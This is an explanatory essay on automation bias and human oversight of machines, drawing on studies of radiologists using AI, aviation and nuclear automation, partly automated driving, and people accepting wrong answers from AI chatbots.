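In the experiment on wrong advice, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but far fewer when it was wrong:

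| Experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In an eye-tracking experiment on missing alarms, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

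Sánchez points out that errors were much more common in these experiments than in clinical use, and that the readings affected no patients. The figures therefore show that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often that bias harms patients.

Experience clearly helped in the first experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Similarly, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

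A newer trial in Sánchez's review supports the same conclusion. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

### When it is sensible not to check

Moray and Inagaki (2000) object in *Attention and Complacency* that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that a person checks something less often than they should, given how often it fails and how serious its failures are. The detection rates and reaction times in the 1992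 simulator report cannot show this. The report also mentions no penalty for missing a fault, and the fault corrected itself after ten seconds.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose the analyst is deciding whether to compare an AI summary with the original document. Let *p* be the chance that the summary contains a serious error, *d* the chance that she finds the error if she checks, *L* the loss if she doesn't find it, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays if

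*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a check takes 6 minutes, she finds 60% of errors, and each error she misses adds 200 minutes to her work. Checking then saves her time only if the error rate is above 6 / (0.6 × 200) = 5%. But an error also harms the committee and the town. If the total loss, including hers, is 1,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile overall when the error rate is above 6 / (0.6 × 1,000) = 1%.

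| Error rate | Average saving to her | Average saving to everyone | Is a 6-minute check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 60 minutes | Yes |
| 5% | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | For everyone together, but she only breaks even |
| 2% | 2.4 minutes | 12 minutes | For everyone together, but not for her |
| 1% | 1.2 minutes | 6 minutes | Everyone together breaks even |
| 0.5% | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes | No |

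At error rates between 1% and 5%, not checking is sensible for her but worse for everyone together. At 2%, checking all 40 summaries takes her four hours and saves her about an hour and a half, but it saves everyone together eight hours. She can skip the checks without being careless. Reminding her to be vigilant doesn't change this trade-off, but her employer could change it by giving her paid time to check. A programmer who reviews code written by AI agents faces the same problem if most of the harm from a missed defect falls on the code's later users.

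More reliable tools can even let more errors through. Suppose a new version of the summariser cuts the error rate from 6% to 3%. At 6%, the analyst checks every summary, so of the 60 errors in 1,000 summaries, she finds 36 and misses 24. At 3%, she stops checking and all 30 errors get through. The average time lost per summary, across everyone, is still 30 minutes. It used to be 6 minutes of checking plus 24 minutes of losses from missed errors, and now it is all losses. The analyst is better off because she no longer spends time checking, but other people are worse off by the same amount.

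The formula assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and that the person checking is as good at finding rare errors as common ones. The vigilance experiments make the second assumption doubtful. If her chance of finding an error falls from 60% to 30% as errors become rarer, the thresholds double to 10% and 2%. Poor vigilance makes each check worth less, which is a reason to find a better way of checking rather than to add more checks of the same kind.

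She also has to know the error rate, which she can learn only by checking. If she finds 60% of errors, she needs about 100 checks in a row without finding one to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, she needs about 500, which would take her 50 hours. If she stops checking altogether, she won't find out when an update makes the tool worse. Continuing to check a random sample can therefore make sense even when no single check is worth the time, and so can pooling results among many users of the same tool.

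The simulator experiments suggest that people follow this logic only in part. People do worse at other tasks while they look at the meters, so it is reasonable to check less when there are other tasks to do. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, automating one of the three tasks improved people's tracking and monitoring, though the benefit generally shrank with practice. The freed attention was at least useful elsewhere. But a sensible person would watch a program that misses seven faults in 16 more closely than one that misses two, and people in the constant condition apparently did not.

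An average error rate can also be misleading, because some cases are riskier than others. If 2% of summaries contain an error but half the errors are in a tenth of the summaries, the error rate is 10% in that tenth and only 1.1% in the rest. If the analyst could tell which summaries were in that tenth, it would be worth checking them even if she counted only her own losses.

### Radiologists who found more cancers with AI

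Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for examinations scored 8 or more, marks on the areas the AI rated as suspicious.

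According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group were each read by one radiologist. That means roughly 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which matches the 44% fall in workload measured in the trial.

These conditions seem likely to produce complacency. Cancers are rare, the AI is good at spotting them, and most examinations no longer had a second reader who might catch what the first one missed. But the radiologists with AI did better:

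| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last. They matter here because they include cancers that the radiologists overlooked. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. But even 1.18 is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the new method no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or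 how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

The trial measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so it does not show that the radiologists avoided automation bias. They may have found fewer of the cancers the AI missed but more cancers in total. Suppose the AI marks 90 out of 100 cancers, and a radiologist finds 86% of those 90 with the marks, compared with 74% without them. She finds about 11 more. If her detection of the other ten falls from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, she loses about three. Overall, about eight more women get a diagnosis in time for treatment, even though she is subject to automation bias.

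The division of work may explain much of the gain. The AI analysed every image without fatigue and directed the limited second readings to the examinations where cancer was most likely. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but there were fewer readings in total. She could easily check anything the AI marked by looking closely at that area. Sánchez suggests that easy checking is why AI has helped doctors in limited detection tasks like this one but not in the review's one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. To check a written diagnosis, a doctor has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one. This hypothesis is plausible, but no trial in the review tested it directly.

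The Swedish trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. In a South Korean study, a single radiologist read each mammogram, with or without AI, so the AI could not improve results by redirecting second readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support still raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, without a significant change in how many women the radiologists called back for more tests. This suggests that the AI's help with reading is useful on its own, although the study did not assign women at random.

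Faster checks could help the analyst too. If her summariser linked every claim to the passage it came from, a check might take one minute instead of six and find 90% of the errors in those claims. Checking would then be worth her time at any error rate above about 0.6%, even if she counted only her own losses. But links don't help her find what the summary leaves out. If it omits the retired engineer's letter about the dry year, she still has to search the sources to find it, just as a radiologist has to search the whole image for an unmarked cancer.

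## Losing track of the task: too much automation or too little feedback?

Someone who rarely checks a machine may miss its failure. Even if an alarm sounds, she has to work out what state the task is in and what to do next, and people who have been supervising automation are often slow at this. This may be because they have stopped doing the task themselves, in which case giving part of it back to them could help. Or the machine may give them too little information about what it is doing, in which case designers could keep the automation and improve its feedback.

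### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels:

1. Perceiving the relevant facts, such as an aircraft's altitude.
2. Understanding what they mean, such as that the aircraft is too low for this stage of its approach.
3. Projecting what will happen next, such as that it will reach the ground before the runway.

Researchers can measure it by asking people questions during a simulation, such as how high one aircraft is relative to another.

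Automation can weaken all three levels of situation awareness. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) explains that people perceive less of a process when a machine is handling it, because they look at it less. They may also fail to understand what the machine is doing, either because it doesn't display its reasons or because people remember actions they choose themselves better than actions they only watch, which psychologists call the generation effect. Projection suffers too, because anyone who misunderstands the present state will probably mispredict the next one, including what the machine will do.

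A 1992 crash near Strasbourg may be an example. Slides by the consultancy SA Technologies suggest that the crew of an Airbus A320 may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree slope means losing about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended. A pilot who makes this mistake can read the number on the panel correctly but misunderstand what it controls, and so expect the wrong descent.

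The flood-barrier analyst can lose track in a similar way. If her AI summaries don't show that one cost estimate excludes maintenance, she won't foresee the town's yearly bills.

### What happens after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested people on a navigation task with help from an expert system and varied how much control participants had. When the expert system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control participants had was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

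Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing of information. The participants were students who had no other task at the same time, so competition between tasks, which explains much of the complacency in earlier flight simulations, cannot explain this result.

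Later researchers called the broader pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim using a meta-analysis they published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, including the one on navigation, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

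Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team compared rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the designs from least to most automated and again by how well people performed. They counted two designs as tied if the difference in performance was not statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance and −1 if every increase goes with worse performance.

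Suppose people in an experiment do worst with the least automated of three designs, best with the middle one and second best with the most automated one. In two of the three possible pairs of designs, people do better with the more automated design, and in the third they do worse, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Number of studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
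|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of +0.509 would mean that the more automated design did better in about 75% of comparisons. After a breakdown, the more automated design would do worse in about 67%. These figures measure how consistent the effects are, not how large, so a tiny loss in every comparison would still give a correlation of −1.

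Situation awareness fell with more automation in five studies, did not change in four and rose in two. One of the two was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with a correlation of +0.597. The team also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, although people can make such errors for other reasons.

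The most striking result came from six experiments in which the more automated designs chose actions as well as analysing information. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, which helps when they have to take over. For the flood-barrier analyst, the risky step would be moving from a tool that summarises documents to one that recommends a site.

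The evidence for a sharp boundary is thin, however. Judging from the results for individual studies, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the meta-analysis team. The team looked for the boundary only after seeing the overall results. They also found no degree of automation below which the extra benefits came without extra risk, so they rejected the simple rule that a medium degree is best.

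A robotics experiment that Wickens describes illustrates the difference between advice and action. People moved a simulated robot arm, like those astronauts use, while watching it through three cameras. They steered it without help, steered it along an orange line that showed the best path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six trials in which the automation was correct. On the seventh, the system received wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed.

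The autopilot gave the best results when it worked and the worst when the coordinates were wrong. The line alone improved routine performance less, but its failures did little harm. Steering the arm seems to have helped people notice that the path was wrong, even after hours of following a reliable line.

### Do the results hold in real control rooms?

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these results provide little evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

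Those four experiments offer little support for the lumberjack effect. Automation had no significant effect on air traffic controllers on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. The military personnel did worse at the routine task with more automation (−0.816). Airline pilots did better with it (+1), but that study contributed no figures on breakdowns or awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic simulator with four levels of automated procedures. The operators' measured situation awareness rose with automation.

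Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation in practice fits on a single scale. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had defined strict levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. Several airlines dropped these levels because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore propose that researchers consider abandoning levels of automation as a basis for design.

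In their reply to a fuller report of the nuclear research, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that it tested only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect an effect on how well operators handled failures. The same caution applies to the zeros from the other realistic experiments, which mean only that the researchers found no significant difference.

They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When the researchers asked operators directly about out-of-the-loop problems, the operators' ratings did get worse with more automation. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether gains in normal operation came with losses after a failure.

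Their most important objection was that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, while the program that guided operators through their procedures kept working. One would expect more help from a working program to make a fault in the plant easier to handle.

This is a fair defence of the lumberjack effect, but it also narrows what the effect can explain. In his own talk, Wickens illustrates poor monitoring of automation with a near-disaster on a China Airlines flight, in which an engine lost power while the autopilot worked as designed. If such accidents count as evidence about automation, a valve that fails while a program keeps working should count too.

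The two cases also differ in that the nuclear program helped operators deal with the fault, while the autopilot hid it from the pilots. Whether automation reveals or hides a fault may therefore matter as much as how much of the task it does. Wickens and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet know how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

### Norman's case for better feedback

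The design researcher Donald Norman had made the argument about hidden faults decades earlier. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper for a Royal Society meeting published in 1990, he argued that people should blame accidents on too little feedback rather than on "overautomation". Automation had made flying safer and more efficient and worked well under normal conditions, but without enough feedback, people were unprepared when conditions went beyond what it could handle.

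The first case is a China Airlines flight in 1985. The outer right engine of a Boeing 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific, which would normally have made the aircraft turn to the right. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was badly damaged.

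A fuel leak that a pilot reported in 1987 had a better outcome. A three-engine aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet and taking all its fuel from tank 2. The second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling and told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds without alerting anyone.

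Another of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft approached Cape Cod too low. The first officer said so, but the captain did not answer. The captain rarely answered such calls and often flew low. He was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, who was in a poor position to challenge him. This time the captain was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack. The captain did not survive, and the crash seriously injured the first officer and six passengers.

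A similar problem had appeared in a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. Norman concluded that people can lose track of a situation when the machine or person in control doesn't communicate with them.

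He then proposed a thought experiment. A captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another, so the captain isn't flying the aircraft in either case. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot corrects for it silently. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause. If this is right, the captain can give up control without losing track of the flight, as long as he keeps hearing what is happening.

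The comparison is persuasive, but it assumes a talkative first officer. The captain in the Cape Cod case was also a human colleague, and he was so unresponsive that his silence did not seem alarming. Even a talkative officer may not notice a gradual change, or may think it too minor to mention. Norman planned to test the thought experiment formally but offered no results.

Norman's cases also show that information works as feedback only if people notice it. During the engine failure and the fuel leak, the autopilots turned the pilots' control wheels as they corrected the aircraft, so anyone looking at the wheel could in theory have seen the problem. But when Norman took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. Other cockpit work had drawn attention away from the wheel, and its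 position was not very noticeable anyway.

Norman wanted machines to keep people informed more or less continuously, as members of a good crew do in ordinary conversation, without becoming "back-seat" drivers. He did not propose more alarms, because an alarm that goes off whenever a single reading passes a fixed limit is often unreliable, and a cockpit full of such alarms is distracting. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such machines.

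### Why a middling machine may be the worst kind

Norman thought that the automation of his day was intelligent enough to take over a task from people, but not to handle every abnormal event or recognise what people needed to know. He therefore argued that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

With less automation, a pilot on the China Airlines flight would have had to hold the aircraft straight and would have felt it pull harder and harder to the right. A more intelligent autopilot could have detected that its corrections were unusually large and alerted the crew. A perfect one would have handled every situation itself, leaving no need for a pilot or feedback.

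The second option is harder than it sounds. Norman said that a competent programmer could easily make a system detect one known problem, such as a steadily growing correction, but the next problem would involve different equipment and clues. A general system must infer from the fuel settings that all the fuel should come from tank 2, detect that tank 3 is emptying, and determine whether and when to tell the crew.

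He also explained that designers neglected feedback because the machine works without it. An engineer asked to build an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level has done the job once the aircraft stays level. The missing feedback causes trouble only when something unexpected happens, which may be years later.

Norman presented his conclusion as the opposite of the usual one, since he thought the automation was not powerful enough. But making automation more powerful can mean only improving its feedback, or also having it take over more of the task. An autopilot that comments on its corrections is more intelligent but does no more of the flying. One that also diagnoses the engine and decides where to land does much more. Many people who worry about over-automation would welcome the better feedback.

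Whether a given degree of automation is too much depends partly on feedback. If better feedback helps people follow the task and take over, they lose less by doing less of it themselves. Adding feedback can therefore fix an over-automated design even if the machine still does as much as before. The two explanations still differ on how much of the loss feedback can remove.

### Telling the two explanations apart

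Automating a task usually removes feedback as well as work, so most comparisons between more and less automation cannot show which change makes people lose track of the task. For example, a pilot who lets go of the controls stops deciding how to steer and also stops feeling the forces on the controls.

An experiment could separate the two by varying the person's role and the feedback independently. Suppose it measured how often people dealt successfully with a failure, with these invented results:

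| Who carries out the task | Poor feedback | Good feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The person, with the machine's advice | 80% | 85% |
| The machine, with the person watching | 40% | ? |

If missing feedback is the whole problem, the last figure should be about 85%, because with good information, people who only watch would do as well as those who act. If passivity is the whole problem, it should stay close to 40%. A figure in between would mean both matter.

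The robotics experiment comes close to comparing the two rows. People had the same camera views and the same orange line whether they steered the arm or watched the autopilot, but they handled the failure worse when watching. This suggests that giving up control is itself harmful. The comparison isn't perfect, since steering also lets people feel how their own movements relate to the arm's.

In the same talk, Wickens describes an air traffic experiment that varied the feedback instead. All 48 participants had air traffic control experience. A program recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to a third one. Controllers normally see traffic on a map from above, which makes vertical conflicts hard to picture. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes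 and the recommended path.

The side view slightly improved routine performance, greatly reduced the harm from the first failure, and improved answers to questions about the traffic. Wickens calls this kind of improvement a possible "free lunch", because lowering the degree of automation instead would have given up some of automation's benefits. The program gave both groups the same kind of advice, so the result supports Norman's view.

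But the side view both explained the program and supplied altitude information that was hard to see on the ordinary display, so it might have helped even controllers who had no automation. The experiment shows that better information can make people less vulnerable to a machine's mistakes, but not that poor feedback from the machine had caused the whole problem, or that people with good feedback do as well as they would if they made the decisions themselves. Wickens notes that nobody had yet run the full experiment, with failures at both low and high degrees of automation.

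Driving offers a different kind of test, because a driver has an excellent source of feedback in the windscreen. In partly automated driving, the car controls its speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared this with manual driving. They measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium:

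| Measure | Change with partial automation |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant change (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.08 to 0.15) |
| Looking away from the road and other areas relevant to driving | Up by 0.51 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | Up by 0.28 |
| Side tasks in simulators only | Up by 0.76 |
| Side tasks on real roads only | No significant change (estimate: up by 0.11) |

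Drivers looked away from the road more, although they could see it as well as before. Missing feedback is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because feedback helps only if people pay attention to it. Checking the car's instruments does not fully explain the increase either, since drivers also looked more at other places away from the road.

The evidence on side tasks is weaker. The simulator figure comes from only three groups of drivers, and Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The true increase may therefore be smaller than 0.28. Vasta and Biondi found no such signs in the results on where drivers looked.

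The unchanged workload suggests that watching a car that might make a mistake can take as much effort as driving it. However, workload measures capture mental effort of any kind, so they can't show how much of it went into following the traffic. One common measure is how fast drivers respond to a signal unrelated to driving, but a slow response could mean either that they are overloaded or that they have stopped paying attention.

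These studies also don't address part of Norman's case. A windscreen shows the road, but not whether the car has detected the cyclist ahead or is close to the limit of what it can handle. Vasta and Biondi did not compare cars that gave more of this information with cars that gave less. They also excluded studies that looked only at how drivers take over, so their results don't show how much looking away harms drivers when the automation fails.

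Together, the experiments support both explanations. Better information can prevent much of the harm from a failure, but people who only watch tend to look less and may understand less of what they see. Feedback should therefore work best when it draws attention to a problem early enough for the person to respond. That is harder in a car than in an aircraft, where pilots may have several minutes to respond.

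Norman (2014), in *The Human Side of Automation*, repeated that machines must signal when they are nearing their limits, but put more weight on attention. The more reliable a system is, the less its supervisor has to do and the more her mind wanders. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 90 feet every second, and a driver may have only a second or two to react. Norman therefore wanted fully automated cars eventually and, until then, cars that keep drivers making decisions. A driver might choose where to turn and how fast to go, while the car controlled how much to steer and brake.

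## Accepting finished answers from AI

Drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road more, even though they could easily watch it. People who get a finished answer from an AI system have to go looking to see what it is based on. The system has already gathered and interpreted the material, and it has often written up the result in a form the user could send straight to someone else. Researchers have used experiments, browsing records, surveys and, in one well-known study, recordings of brain activity to study how this affects people's engagement.

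### What a finished answer removes

Cognitive offloading, the use of aids to save mental effort, has a drawback even in simple cases. People who can look something up tend to forget it faster, which is known as the Google effect. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) traces this effect from search engines to AI.

Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading from cognitive surrender by the order of events. In offloading, a person thinks about the problem, gets help with part of it, and then thinks about what to do with the result. In surrender, she glances at the problem, gets an answer and gives it as her own.

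Suppose someone who has never gardened wants to grow vegetables. With an ordinary search engine, she chooses search words, guesses which pages are worth opening and reads a few. One page recommends sowing beans in April and another in June. To understand why, she has to notice that the first writer lives somewhere warmer, and she learns that timing depends on frost. If a friend asks her for advice, she has to decide what matters and put it in her own words. An AI summary might simply recommend sowing after the last frost. That is correct and much quicker to read, but she has not searched, compared or composed anything. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, a study of how students look for information, likewise describes conventional search as taking more effort but creating chances to tell good sources from bad ones.

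A fluent answer may also make further thought seem unnecessary. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat confident, well-written output as authoritative, which weakens the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. A clumsy answer, or one that contradicts their expectations, could strengthen that doubt. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not vary how fluent the answers were.

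### Learning from summaries or from links

The marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun directly tested what happens when people don't do the searching and comparing themselves. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports their seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, Melumad and Yun randomly assigned people to learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either web links or a summary by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The participants then wrote advice to a friend.

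Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, reports that the people who used AI felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and contained fewer facts. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports that they also spent less time learning and felt less ownership of the advice. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched the topic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the raters found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

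Melumad and Yun ruled out the possibility that the AI users gave thinner advice simply because they saw less information. In one experiment, 1,979 people each typed a single query and then saw the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary. The summary still led to thinner advice. The same difference appeared in another experiment, which kept everyone on Google and compared its standard results with its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages.

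Adding web links to ChatGPT's answers did not help much. In an experiment with about 800 people, only about one in four clicked on any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. People given the links still had shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary search.

These designs are strong for showing that the format of information changes what people do with it, but they are weaker evidence about what people know. Melumad and Yun judged depth of knowledge from what participants reported and the advice they wrote, and someone may write short, dull advice because she doesn't care, even if she knows enough to write better. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Some later experiments used topics that mattered to participants personally and found the same pattern, which makes indifference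 a less likely explanation.

The time saved also counts in favour of the summaries. A person who spends five minutes on a summary and writes adequate advice may have chosen better than one who spends half an hour and writes excellent advice, depending on what the friend needs. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to that of traditional search when the AI was correct. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found that AI reduced students' mental effort but also the depth of their scientific research. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions but advises against relying on it alone for deep, general knowledge of a subject.

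### Following wrong answers

Unlike Melumad and Yun, Shaw and Nave deliberately gave people false information, in three experiments that tested how often people accept an AI system's wrong answers. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Most people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

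In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, while 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it.

They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This had a large effect on their scores:

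| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the AI rated their confidence 11.7 points higher on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. Melumad and Yun's participants sensed that they had learned less from AI. The two results are compatible, because people can know they haven't learned much about a problem and still feel sure they have the right answer.

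The 79.8% figure includes many mistakes people would have made without the AI, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Having the AI available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles where it was wrong, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat window makes no difference, the loss where people did open it was about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points. So out of every 100 puzzles on which people consulted a faulty AI, they followed it on about 80, but would have solved only about 27 of those 80 without it.

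Time pressure did not make people consult the AI more. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which had 485 participants, those given only 30 seconds per puzzle consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those with unlimited time. Frequent users still answered 71.3% of puzzles correctly when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, though the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. About a third of all participants consulted the AI once or never, so passive use was common but far from universal.

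Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were better at resisting them. These are correlations, and the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so some people's trust may have reflected how the session had gone.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

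### Sensible delegation or uncritical acceptance?

Shaw and Nave classify what people did after consulting an AI that gave a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, people followed the AI in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7%, they overrode it and solved the puzzle, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

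This classification uses people's answers to infer what they were thinking. Someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, though she was engaged throughout. People who rejected the AI's answer are counted as having offloaded, even if the AI gave them no help.

A better test of scrutiny is whether people follow right answers more often than wrong ones. If they accept answers without testing them, the two rates should be about the same. Shaw and Nave's figures allow this comparison for every condition in which people could consult the AI:

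| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2, unlimited time | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

In the first four rows, people showed little sign of telling good answers from bad ones. The effect of time pressure on how well they told them apart was not statistically significant. In the last row, Shaw and Nave gave participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people became much more selective, so many of those who had accepted wrong answers without reward or feedback could probably have rejected them but had little reason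 to try.

This partly excuses the participants. In the other conditions they gained nothing from a correct answer, and everyday use of ChatGPT had probably given them reason to trust it with short puzzles. They could not know that the researchers had sabotaged it. Sensibly delegating a trivial task to a normally reliable tool produces the same behaviour as surrender.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to an AI solved about 51% of puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. They solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they had followed a less accurate AI just as readily, they would have matched the people working alone even if it was right only 36% of the time (0.36 × 71.0 + 0.64 × 31.5 ≈ 45.8). When the AI was right, most of their remaining mistakes came from puzzles on which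 they hadn't consulted it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Their participants used GPT-4o, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so this argument is now stronger for puzzles of this kind.
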